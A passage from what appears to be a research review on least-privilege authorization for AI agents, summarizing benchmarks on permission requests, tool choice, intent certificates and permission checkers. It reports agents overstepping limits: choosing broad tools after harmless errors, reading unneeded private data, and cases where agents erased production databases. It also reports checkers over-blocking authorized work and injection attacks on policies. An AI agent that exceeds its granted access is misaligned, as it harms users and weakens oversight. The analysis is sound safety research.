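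None of these remedies helps much with a request such as "do what Jane's email says", which limits where the agent looks but not what it does. A ceiling low enough to stop an attacker who can edit that email would also block much of what Jane might legitimately ask for. The user has to give a more specific request, or accept a high ceiling and rely on the agent to request little access beneath it.

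## Do agents ask for more than they need?

A high ceiling is safe only if the agent requests little access beneath it. Several studies from 2026 measured how much agents take when nobody is attacking them, and their rates of excess run from about 1% to more than 90%. One reason for this range is that the studies cover different behaviors. In the invoice task, an agent could take too much in any of these ways:

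- naming permissions: it writes a list of the access it wants and includes permission to change mail settings
- choosing among tools: it has one tool that searches mail and another that exports the whole mailbox, and it picks the export
- using access it already holds: it can read the mailbox, so it opens supplier contracts as well as invoices

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. Only naming permissions is strictly an exact request. Excess that an attacker causes through injected text is a separate problem.

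### Naming permissions

Requesting exact permissions depends most on how well agents can name them, which researchers have studied least. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. Its benchmark, AuthBench, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name that Sharma and colleagues built for PAuth. In each of its 120 tasks, a model receives an instruction and a terminal environment, and writes a policy that lists the files the task may read, write and execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs check whether the task still works under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

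Frontier models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task needed and also granted others that it never used or that exposed sensitive files. This can happen when an instruction to run a report doesn't mention the configuration file the report program reads, and a nearby folder of customer records looks relevant. Telling the model to be more cautious would remove some of the unnecessary permissions, but probably some of the necessary ones too.

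More reasoning before answering didn't help. It made each model's errors more consistent, with some models writing broad policies that exposed sensitive files and others writing policies too strict for the task to work. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model trying to find every access the task needs and reject every access it doesn't in a single pass. They had the model first simulate the task and write a generous policy, then check each entry. This reduced successful attacks for every model tested. For models that tended to grant too little, it also raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%.

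Agents also name permissions when they delegate work. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses the ClawArena-Team benchmark, in which a main agent creates sub-agents and chooses the tools and files each one can use. The benchmark scores precision, the share of granted access that the work required. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, scored 59.9% for tools and 35.4% for files, so roughly two thirds of the file access it granted was unnecessary. A smaller model from the same family scored 48.1% and 21.7%. Some of CapScope's remaining failures came from the same kind of mistake.

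These results are discouraging for agents that write their own permission lists, but they concern files and sub-agents. An agent that requests OAuth scopes chooses from a published list of names, which is more like choosing a tool.

### Choosing among tools that would all work

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, business and healthcare. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three with narrow access and three with broader access. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that any of the six can complete the task, so the agent never needs a broad tool. The researchers also made calls to the narrow tools fail with harmless errors, such as a dropped connection. A scenario counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a broad tool within five turns while a narrow one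 remains untried.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%. The three models below 10% were Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

The errors led GPT-5.2 to use broad tools much more often. It used one in 53 scenarios but started with one in only 5. It switched after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Some of this is forgivable, since a person whose first two tools failed might also try something different. But a dropped connection is no reason to think that the agent lacks access. If a mail search times out, exporting the whole mailbox may well work, and the user may never learn about the export.

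Most models were more likely to use administrator-level authority or skip a safety check than to extend an action to extra users or resources. For instance, Qwen3.5-397B skipped a safety check in 45.7% of the scenarios where it could do so, and extended an action to extra users or resources in 13.1% of the scenarios where it could do that.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. The researchers tested ten models on email, shopping and file tasks that involved "skills". A skill is a set of written instructions for a type of work, including what the agent may do. In one test, for each of 600 requests, the model chose a skill from a library of 20. In the other, for each of 1,543 requests, it received the right skill with its full instructions and chose tools from a list of about 60. The researchers ranked every skill and tool on a five-level scale, from observing to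 bulk or administrative control, but didn't show the models these levels.

Overall failure rates ran from 35.5% to 52.7% for skills and from 45.2% to 66.6% for tools. They depended heavily on the request:

| Test and type of request | Failure rates across ten models |
|---|---|
| Choosing a skill, clear request | 3.3–16.7% |
| Choosing a skill, wording that suggests a wider scope than needed | 75.3–87.3% |
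| Choosing tools, clear request | 4.5–50.9% |
| Choosing tools, when a broad tool needs fewer details | 75.0–97.8% |
| Choosing tools, request near the limit of the skill | 71.1–96.0% |

Broad tools are often easier to call. An agent has to specify which message to move when it calls a tool that moves one message, while a tool that reorganizes the mailbox may require no input. FORTIS deliberately includes this incentive to choose the broader tool, and real services often do too.

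The tool results need careful interpretation because the scoring is strict. A choice counts as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the reference set, even if that tool is no more powerful than the ones in the set. The failure rate also includes empty and unreadable answers, which account for 22.8 percentage points of GPT-5.4's 66.6%.

The models that Li and colleagues tested often requested too little access as well as too much, which also happened in the file-permission tests. Li and colleagues conclude that models err only toward more privilege, but their failure rate leaves out choices that were too narrow. Those made up 17% to 29% of each model's tool choices, calculated by subtracting the exact matches and the failures from 100%.

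More capable models didn't reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both tests, but GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini on both. Newer models, which may behave differently, have since replaced most of these.

### A near-perfect score on real permissions

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, got a very different result with permissions that Microsoft and Google publish. Six frontier models, each from a different company, chose permissions for 285 tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 mail, files and other services. Each model saw a shuffled list of minimal and larger grants, all sufficient for the task, and had to pick the one that gave the least additional authority. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions.

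Differences between the tests partly explain this apparent contradiction. Xu's models were explicitly told to minimize access, unlike those in the FORTIS skill test, and none of their tools failed. Some of the larger grants were also easy to rule out because they were a minimal grant plus one more permission. GPT-5.2's first choices in ToolPrivBench were about as good, since it began with a narrow tool in 539 of 544 scenarios. Capable models seem to choose well when they can compare the options side by side and nothing goes wrong. Xu says the experiment doesn't measure how often agents ask for too much in free-form requests, where they could also ask for too little or name a scope that doesn't exist.

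The 99.0% figure also doesn't show how often a less risky option was available. Xu measured the risk of each grant in four ways: how many operations it allows, how many of those change something, how many services it reaches, and whether it includes administrative functions. In 22.1% of the decisions, another option on the list was no riskier on any of the four measures and less risky on at least one.

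A minimal grant can still be a poor choice because "minimal" has a narrow meaning here. Let *T* be the operations a task needs and *A*(*F*) the operations that a grant *F* allows. *F* is sufficient if *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*). It is minimal if no other sufficient grant *G* satisfies

*A*(*G*) ⊊ *A*(*F*),

that is, if no other grant does the job while allowing only part of what *F* allows. A huge grant can pass this test if every smaller one includes some operation that the huge one lacks.

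For example, a program that lists and creates OAuth permission grants in Microsoft Graph can use either of two permissions. `Directory.ReadWrite.All` reaches 355 endpoints, the addresses at which a service accepts calls, and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` reaches 11. Both count as minimal because each reaches something the other doesn't. An agent that chose the first would therefore get a perfect score for restraint, even though it could reach more than thirty times as many endpoints as with the second. Microsoft's four-level privilege scale puts both permissions at level 4, so it doesn't show the difference either.

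### When "smallest" has no single answer

In the Graph example, most people would pick the permission with 11 endpoints. Other cases are harder. Suppose an agent has to read metadata about a project in BigQuery, Google's service for analyzing large datasets. Google publishes two minimal scopes that would work, and Xu counted what each one allows:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
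| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

The `bigquery` scope reaches fewer services, but an agent holding it could do more damage to the data. The `cloud-platform.read-only` scope reaches almost three times as many services and, by this count, allows some changes despite its name. With no smaller scope available, a company worried about leaks would prefer `bigquery`, and one worried about tampering would prefer `cloud-platform.read-only`.

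Xu found more than one minimal grant for 29.8% to 33.3% of Microsoft Graph tasks, depending on the type of authorization, and for 3.2% of Google tasks built from related operations. The tasks came from the structure of the companies' permission tables, so real agents may encounter such tasks more or less often. Still, the gap between the two companies suggests that the design of the permission catalog strongly affects how often a task has more than one minimal grant.

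When a task has several minimal grants, their risk ranking can depend on the measure used. Two of the four risk measures rank the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of pairs on Google and 15.7% to 23.4% of pairs in the two main types of Graph authorization.

Like an agent, a deriver could interpret the user's sentence correctly and still have no single smallest scope to return. Combining the risks into one score would select a scope, but the choice would depend on how each risk was weighted. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. An organization could also adopt a rule in advance, such as preferring the scope that allows fewer changes when a task only reads data.

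An enforcer that checks individual calls can avoid much of this. In the BigQuery example, the deriver could allow only the operations that read project metadata, whatever scope the token has. The choice of scope would then matter mainly if someone stole the token or the agent found a way around the enforcer.

Services could also offer narrower scopes. Both BigQuery scopes cover the task, so a new scope containing only the permissions they share would be smaller than either. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) suggests a similar change for agents that work with other agents. In its example, a vacation-booking agent needs only the user's free dates but can see medical appointments because it has access to the whole calendar. The paper proposes a permission for availability alone.

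Telling agents how many operations each grant allows helps somewhat. When models chose among minimal grants by name alone, they picked the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. When Xu added the operation counts, this rose to 79.9%. Three of the six models then picked the narrowest grant almost every time, while the other three did so in only 53.1% to 76.5% of decisions. These three models may have based their choices on something else, such as how many changes a grant permits, but we can't tell from these results.

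### Using access already held

An agent given sensible permissions can still use more of them than its task requires. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes two cases outside the laboratory in which the user had asked for ordinary work. A Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment in 2025, and a Cursor agent erased a company's production database and its backup during a migration in 2026.

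*OverAct* measures a quieter version of this, in which the agent reads private information it doesn't need. A user might ask a banking agent to check her balance, and the agent also retrieves her transactions and card details. The benchmark has 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and email, with six tools in each area. Human annotators marked the smallest set of tools that each request literally called for. The main score is

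SIR = |*A*_actual| / |*A*_minimal|,

the number of tools the agent called divided by the number it needed. A score of 1 means that it called the right number, though not necessarily the right tools.

All seven models scored above 1, from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more of the necessary calls than any other model, so its low score is not a clear advantage. On average, the agents made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request.

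The wording of the request mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. Each task came in precise, moderate and vague versions that needed exactly the same tools. The models made almost exactly the necessary calls when the wording was precise, but called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when it was vague. Changing the randomness of the models' answers made no significant difference, and the effect of adding more tools leveled off at about 24 tools.

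The paper explains this as a lopsided bet. Let θ be the probability that a tool is needed, *c*⁻ the cost of leaving out a needed call and *c*⁺ the cost of making an unnecessary one. Skipping the tool has an expected cost of θ*c*⁻, and calling it has an expected cost of (1 − θ)*c*⁺. Calling it is therefore cheaper whenever

θ > *c*⁺ / (*c*⁻ + *c*⁺).

If leaving something out seems nine times as bad to an agent as looking at too much, it should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being useful. A vague request raises many tools above that threshold. This explanation fits the results, and the behavior would be a natural result of training models to be helpful, but the researchers offer it as an interpretation and haven't tested whether it describes what happens inside the models.

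Annotators rated 340 of the unnecessary calls and considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% welcome. The unwanted share was 93.3% for precise requests and 63.9% for vague ones. Someone who asks "how are my finances?" may be glad to see more than her balance. The benchmark's strict definition of need therefore overstates the problem somewhat for vague requests, but most of the unnecessary calls were still unwanted.

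Giving the models an exact list of permitted tools brought the average score down to 0.96, and they still made almost all the necessary calls. But when the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. The "Intent Echo" restatement described earlier didn't help, with a score of 1.74, slightly above the average without it.

On moderate and vague requests, requiring agents to justify each planned call worsened their score from 2.28 to 2.42 (lower is better). Requiring them to remove unnecessary calls from their plan improved it to 1.74. Doing both improved it to 1.68, but agents missed a few more calls. Apparently a model can find a reason for almost any call, so making it remove unnecessary calls is more useful than making it justify them.

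### How human programmers compare

Human developers also request more access than they need. In 2011, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues analyzed 940 Android apps and found that about a third requested permissions they never used. Most of those apps had only a few extra permissions. The researchers concluded that developers were generally trying to request the right ones but were confused by poor documentation. For example, some developers requested camera access even though their apps only took pictures through the phone's own camera app, which required no permission.

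Websites have a similar record when they request personal data through OAuth. In 2021, Srivathsan Morkonda and colleagues studied popular sites that let people sign in with a Google, Facebook, Apple or LinkedIn account. Many requested different amounts of personal data depending on which account the user chose. A site that works with the smaller amount from one provider probably doesn't need the larger amount from another.

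These figures aren't directly comparable with the results for agents, because an app counted as over-privileged if it had a single unused permission, while the agent benchmarks score individual tasks, often ones designed to tempt the agent. But the history suggests that unclear permissions and weak incentives normally lead to excess permissions, and that a better model wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

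An app's permission list is the same for everyone who installs that version, so a reviewer can examine it once, whereas an agent may make a new request for every task. An unused permission in an app does no harm until someone exploits it or an update starts using it, but agents in the *OverAct* tests actually read the extra data.

### Training agents to take less

General safety training doesn't seem to fix the problem. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of unnecessary broad tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's rate of unnecessary broad tool use fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense, because a user who asks an agent to check her calendar has requested nothing harmful, so the agent shouldn't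 refuse.

Training aimed directly at the behavior works better. Yang and colleagues first trained models on examples of comparing the tools' privileges and retrying narrow tools after errors. They then rewarded the models for finishing tasks without broad tools, with the largest penalty for choosing a broad tool first. After this training, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool unnecessarily in 27.0% of ToolPrivBench scenarios that weren't in the training data, down from 64.9%, and its general abilities barely changed.

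Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks that it carried out in a sandbox. They scored its authority on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. If **z** holds the highest level the agent reached on each dimension during a task, and **z**_req holds the levels the task needs, the excess is

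Δ = max(**z** − **z**_req, 0),

calculated separately for each dimension. In the invoice task, a rule that forwarded future mail to Dana would exceed the allowance for lasting changes, even if the agent stayed within the other five. Blocked attempts also count, so the model can't improve its score by relying on the sandbox to stop it.

Training on 1,500 tasks reduced the share of runs that finished the task with excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79%. But the model did no better on ToolPrivBench until it had 400 more training tasks, half of them modeled on the kinds of situations in that benchmark:

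| Result | Before training | After 1,500 tasks | After 400 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed its own type of task safely | 64.4% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Used a broad tool unnecessarily in ToolPrivBench | 45.2% | 45.0% | 38.1% |
| The same, with an instruction to minimize privilege | 41.2% | 37.9% | 26.7% |

The model seems to have learned restraint in situations like those it was trained on, and only partly in general. The results also come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of the researchers' own tasks, the model from that run completed 97.6% safely, and the models from the other two completed about 86% safely. These numbers support Tu and Tu's recommendation to use training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

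The main obstacle to naming exact permissions is a lack of good examples. A record of a successful task shows which files a sub-agent opened, but not which ones it had to open. *From Procedures to Permissions* starts from agent skills instead, because their step-by-step instructions indicate what each step requires. A stronger model carried out tasks based on these instructions, a check removed the faulty runs, and the remaining 2,871 became training data.

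After training on permissions, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's precision (the share of granted access that was necessary) rose from 59.9% to 73.3% for tools and from 35.4% to 59.5% for files. It also completed more tasks, so it wasn't simply granting too little access. Two other training sets, which taught collaboration and tool use but not permissions, made precision worse. Even after permissions training, about 40% of the file access the model granted was unnecessary.

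### What this means for each design

These results are evidence against having the model write its own list of exact permissions, especially from a vague instruction, but they are much weaker evidence against the Model Context Protocol's arrangement, in which the service names the permissions for each operation. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's services, using a program that took the narrowest available grant at each step. In at least 98.8% of them, the program ended up with the smallest grant that covered the whole workflow. Asking one step at a time therefore adds almost no unneeded access on Google's services, provided that the steps are necessary and something picks the narrowest grant for each.

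The ToolPrivBench results also suggest that an agent should be able to request wider access when a service refuses a call for lack of permission, but not when a connection drops. Ordinary software can tell these errors apart, so this rule doesn't depend on the model's judgment after a few failures. Systems that ask the agent to justify its requests should also have a separate step that removes unnecessary ones. A justification may help a reviewer, but it didn't restrain the agent in the *OverAct* tests.

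Intent requests stop the agent from setting its own limits, which helps because some models set them badly. But they don't make the user's request any clearer. If the deriver is a language model, it has to interpret the same vague wording that led agents to call 2.7 times as many tools as necessary. It does so before any tool has failed, however, and it can ask the user what she meant. When agents in the *OverAct* tests asked for clarification, their score fell to 1.09. They also made fewer of the necessary calls, but this drop would probably have been smaller if the benchmark had answered their questions.

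Agents used any extra permissions on their lists. This gives some support to the capability approach, because an agent that holds references to only four invoices has no extra access to use. But the tests with exact lists left out the work of deciding what access a task needs, because the researchers already knew.

The same finding suggests that generous ceilings are risky in hybrid designs. Exact grants beneath the ceiling help only if something checks whether the agent needs what it requests, and CapScope's filter checks only whether requests fall under the ceiling. A hybrid design could add the second pass that Yan and colleagues used, which checks whether each entry has a basis in the task. That pass would have to run before the agent reads anything hostile, or in a separate model that never does.

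## Can a trusted component derive the right scope from a sentence?

A deriver may misread the user's request, for example by treating "this month's invoices" as every invoice in the mailbox. It may also read the request correctly but set the wrong limits because the user left some unstated. A better model should misread less often, but no model can reliably infer limits that the user never stated. Error rates often combine the two problems, so a high rate can mean either that the deriver misreads requests or that the requests are incomplete.

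The scope also has to be much more detailed than the sentence it comes from. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization envelope" for a record that limits a task's operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation. A user who writes "triage these tickets" has specified hardly any of these limits.

### Intent certificates

Zhu and Wang's version of such a record is the intent certificate, which a server derives from the user's message and keeps for a short time. It contains:

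- the kinds of action the request allows and excludes, from a list of ten that includes reading, creating, deleting and exporting
- limits on resources, such as record numbers or a range of dates
- limits on effects, such as an amount or a maximum number of items
- a confidence score, and how far a call may go without review
- an expiry time, and identifiers that tie the certificate to one request and one user

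For "create a new entry for yesterday with amount 23.50", the certificate lets the agent draft one record with that date and amount. If the agent proposes an entry for 2350, the server rejects it, even though creating an entry is the right kind of action. For "delete record rec-123 because it is a duplicate", the agent can propose deleting rec-123, subject to review, but not rec-124.

The server uses the certificate twice. Before the agent plans anything, the server hides the tools that the request doesn't call for. Then, for each call to a tool *t* with arguments *x* and a predicted effect *ê*, it checks that

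Class(*t*) ⊆ *I*⁺, Class(*t*) ∩ *I*⁻ = ∅, *B*_R(*x*) = 1 and *B*_E(*ê*) = 1.

Here *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the allowed and excluded kinds of action, and *B*_R and *B*_E test the limits on resources and effects. If a call fails any test, the server refuses it or asks the user to clarify. If it passes them all, the server may run it at once or hold it as a draft for someone to approve, depending on the risk and the confidence score. An entry for 2350 passes both tests on the kind of action, so the server can catch the mistake only if the certificate has the right amount.

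### The right action with the wrong limits

Zhu and Wang asked three open-weight models to write certificates for 55 requests each and compared the results with reference certificates:

| Model | Kind of action correct | Exact resources correct | Limits on effects correct | High-risk requests wrongly marked for immediate execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 58% | 91% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73% | 18% | 78% | 43% |
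| Qwen3-Next-80B | 78% | 18% | 78% | 0% |

The models usually identified that a user wanted to delete something, but they were much worse at recording exactly what. The model that interpreted requests most accurately was also the worst at recognizing which ones needed review. Some of the resource errors may be differences in labeling, since the models used several names for the same kind of limit. None of these models is close to the current frontier.

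In a larger test of 306 trials, the same models wrote the certificates and acted as the agent. Of these trials, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request. The system executed no unsafe action, but it accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request. In 24 of the 40, the agent tried to create a record that exceeded the request, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description steered the agent toward creating a draft that the certificate should have ruled out. A draft changes no records until someone approves it, but it takes up a reviewer's time and may mislead them.

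The 40 drafts are a better measure of the deriver than the absence of unsafe executions, because the system underneath the certificates already turns risky changes into drafts. In a scripted comparison of 176 tasks, the system executed nothing unsafe with or without the certificates. Zhu and Wang did not test real models with the certificates switched off.

None of the 108 trials with harmless requests finished without review. In 36, the system produced a draft for approval, and in 67, the agent wrote a malformed call. That is a poor result for the prototype as a whole, but it isn't good evidence that the certificates were wrong, because a malformed call can fail even when the certificate is correct.

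Zhu and Wang also rescored the recorded trials with stricter checks on the limits. These checks would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts, but would also have cut the drafts for harmless requests from 36 to 15. They wrote the checks after looking at the failures, so the checks may not work as well on new requests. The tasks were synthetic, and Zhu and Wang wrote both the tasks and the reference certificates, so we don't know how the system would handle requests from real users or whether other people would agree on the correct limits.

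Models also make mistakes when someone has written the limits down. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested how well models translate 372 written access policies into Rego, a language that software can enforce. A single prompt produced effective, correct code for 15.3% of them. This rose to 50.3% with a pipeline that first split each policy into parts, such as the subject, action and condition, and then tested the code. People write access policies to specify who may do what, so a casual request to an assistant is probably harder to translate.

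### Matching a task to a list of scopes

Deriving the right scope is easier if the trusted component only has to choose from existing permissions. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent's exact request but checks it against the user's task. A trusted proxy records the task before passing it to the agent, and the authorization server then issues a token for the requested scopes that match the recorded task.

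One way to match tools to a task is to have GPT-4o describe the ideal tool, then have software find the available tool whose description is closest in meaning. The server approves the request only if the agent asked for that tool. In tests, this method almost never approved a wrong tool, but it refused 45% of the right ones. A second method has GPT-4o judge whether each requested tool suits the task. Its judgments were 96% accurate for tasks that needed one tool.

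The second method did worse when tasks needed more tools. It approved 99% of the necessary tools for one-tool tasks, 82% for two-tool tasks and 57% for three-tool tasks. If the three decisions were independent, an agent would be refused at least one necessary tool in about 81% of three-tool tasks (1 − 0.57³). El Helou and colleagues report a similar wrongful refusal rate of 78% for the combined decisions.

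GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably do better. The wording of the tasks also made a large difference. On Toucan, a public dataset, GPT-4o approved 86% of the necessary tools for three-tool tasks. Those tasks often list the actions one by one, while El Helou and colleagues' tasks imply them.

Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use the task to retrieve permissions directly, without waiting for the agent to name any. They trained a small model to represent text as vectors, so that a request lies close to the descriptions of the tools it needs. The system grants up to *k* of the closest permissions, stopping early if the similarity drops sharply. This takes less than 20 milliseconds. They tested it on El Helou and colleagues' dataset, with 1,217 tools to choose from and no task that needed more than three:

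| Maximum number of permissions (*k*) | Requests that received everything they needed | Granted permissions that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 5 | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

For comparison, a general language model, GPT-OSS-120B, first chose relevant servers and then picked tools from them. It found all the necessary tools for 37.4% of requests and none of them for 53.0%. The two-step process may explain why it so often found none, since picking the wrong server first rules out every correct tool.

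With *k* at 10, the system gives an agent less than 1% of the available tools, which is much better than passing along all of the user's permissions. Still, about three quarters of what it grants is unnecessary. Veski and colleagues expect agents to drop the unneeded tools when they delegate work. The results on over-requesting make this doubtful, because agents tended to use whatever extra tools they had. The retrieved set would work better as an upper limit, with something else checking the exact grants within it.

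Both studies probably make the problem look simpler than it is. El Helou and colleagues built their dataset by choosing a set of tools and then having a model write a task that needed them. Every task therefore has one correct answer, whereas real tasks sometimes have several minimal grants. The tests also check only which tools are chosen, so a deriver could get a perfect score and still let the agent send any amount of money to anyone.

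### Limits that depend on earlier steps

Suppose a user asks her agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". An allowlist, a fixed list of tools the agent may use, has to include `list_transactions` and `send_money`. Fixed limits on the tools' arguments can't restrict the agent to the right payment, because it learns the recipient and amount only when it reads the transactions.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, conclude that a policy has to be stateful, meaning that what the agent may do next depends on what it has already done and read. Their system, built at Google with two of the researchers behind Conseca, writes policies as patterns of permitted calls. A policy for the refund could look like this:

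```
list_transactions@tx . send_money(
    recipient=PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
    amount=PREDICATE(matches_a_payment))
```

The dot means "then", and `@tx` saves the transaction history. Each predicate is a short Python function that compares one argument with the saved history. The agent therefore can't pay before reading the history, and it can't pay someone who isn't in it. As in Conseca, a language model writes the policy before the agent starts, but here the model is given only the user's request and the tool documentation. Text in the transaction history therefore can't change the predicates, though it can affect whether a call satisfies them.

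Even this policy would let the agent send $500 to Alice if Alice had sent $10 and Bob had sent $500, because each predicate receives only its own argument. This is partly because the request is worded as if only one person had sent money.

PAuth also computes arguments from earlier results, though only 71 of its 100 test tasks ran without interruption in their original wording. PAuth expects specific calls, while a Sapien policy can allow many ways to reach the same goal, such as by letting the agent search any number of times or do two subtasks in either order. Sapien can also leave part of a policy blank. For "do the tasks on my TODO list", the first policy only lets the agent fetch the list, and Sapien writes the rest once it has the list's contents. This request therefore lets anyone who can edit the list help determine what the agent may do.

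Tiffany and colleagues measured how tight these policies were by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, whose tasks are mostly short, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 87% for an allowlist. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with over 600 tools, Sapien ruled out 64.6%, compared with 32.4% for the allowlist. Task completion stayed within a few percentage points of that of an agent with no policy.

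The comparison is somewhat biased toward stateful policies. The allowlist contained only tool names and didn't restrict arguments, so much of the difference may come from checking arguments at all. Sapien's generator also had a second pass to correct its draft, which the allowlist's generator didn't. But the case for stateful policies doesn't depend on these numbers, because a fixed list can't include a refund amount that isn't known when the list is written.

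Sapien also offers some evidence of how well newer models read requests. Its generators included Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and loose policies accounted for only 1.8% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. A loose policy typically named a folder when it could have named a file. Most of the other successful attacks worked through text that the agent writes, such as a message body, which simple code can't judge.

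When Sapien blocked legitimate work, the cause was often a wrong assumption about data the generator couldn't access. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database called it "London Luxury". Other policies left out a tool the agent needed for reading. These policies reflected what the user wanted, but the generator lacked information about the systems involved. Writing the policies also took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

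Sapien doesn't make a vague request more precise. When the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, its policy for "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either.

### Rules that nobody stated

Agents often carry on when a request leaves out something important. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested this by keeping each task's environment and correct action the same while changing how clearly the instruction described them. Across five agent-model combinations, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Unclear targets made the agents' actions much worse, and hints that an action could do widespread damage barely deterred them.

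A second model that checks each action might catch these mistakes. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. These checkers evaluate one action at a time and don't write a scope in advance, but like a deriver, they must infer what the user authorized.

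In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves. The results for all such tasks were:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
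| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so the table doesn't rank the products. More worryingly, no checker blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

Missing information explains most of the 143 out-of-scope actions, since 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. The rules concerned who owned an object, which environment it was in, or which software component it belonged to. It seems harsh to blame a checker for not applying a rule it had never seen. A careful colleague might leave other people's files alone without being told, but couldn't guess that the user meant only one component. The damage to the user is the same whether or not the checker is to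 blame, and depending on the agent, between 13 and 54 of the 128 tasks ended with changes outside the permitted scope.

The researchers sent the same actions to stronger models from the same companies. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer at the second stage of the check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 authorized actions in a separate set of tasks, up from 23. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because the researchers repeated the decisions.)

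More context didn't reliably help either. In tests using one common procedure with several models, the checkers missed 58% of out-of-scope actions by default, 62% when they could see what the tools had returned, and 59% when they also saw each object's current owner and status. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help if nothing limits the agent to the user's own files.

The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests. For the file cleanup, the new sentence limited deletion to files in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and to the authentication component. On the same recorded actions, misses fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. The checkers also blocked fewer authorized actions, so the rules hadn't simply made them stricter.

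The agents also behaved better when they repeated all 128 tasks with the rules in the request. None of the three proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code improved only from 21% to 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to memory files, which the checker blocked.

These gains are close to a best case. The added rules came from the reference answers the researchers used to label the actions, so the checkers received the criteria they were scored on. Nobody has shown that users would write such complete rules, and the study didn't test partial or mistaken ones. The benchmark also leaves scope vague on purpose, so the miss rates of 54% to 93% are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that most of the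 original errors came from missing rules and that current models apply clear rules fairly well.

### What the deriver needs to know

The trusted component needs the user's sentence, but it usually also needs standing rules that apply across tasks, such as "change only my own files" or "never touch the production environment". A few rules may be enough. Eight rule statements covered all 128 tasks in the permission-checker study, though those tasks were of only four types. A general assistant would need more, and some of its users' preferences would be hard to put into words.

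Zhou and Zhang describe systems that either ask people for their data-sharing preferences or predict those preferences from context. Asking adds information that the request left out. A prediction is a guess, so it seems safer to use it to narrow access than to decide that a payment or deletion is acceptable.

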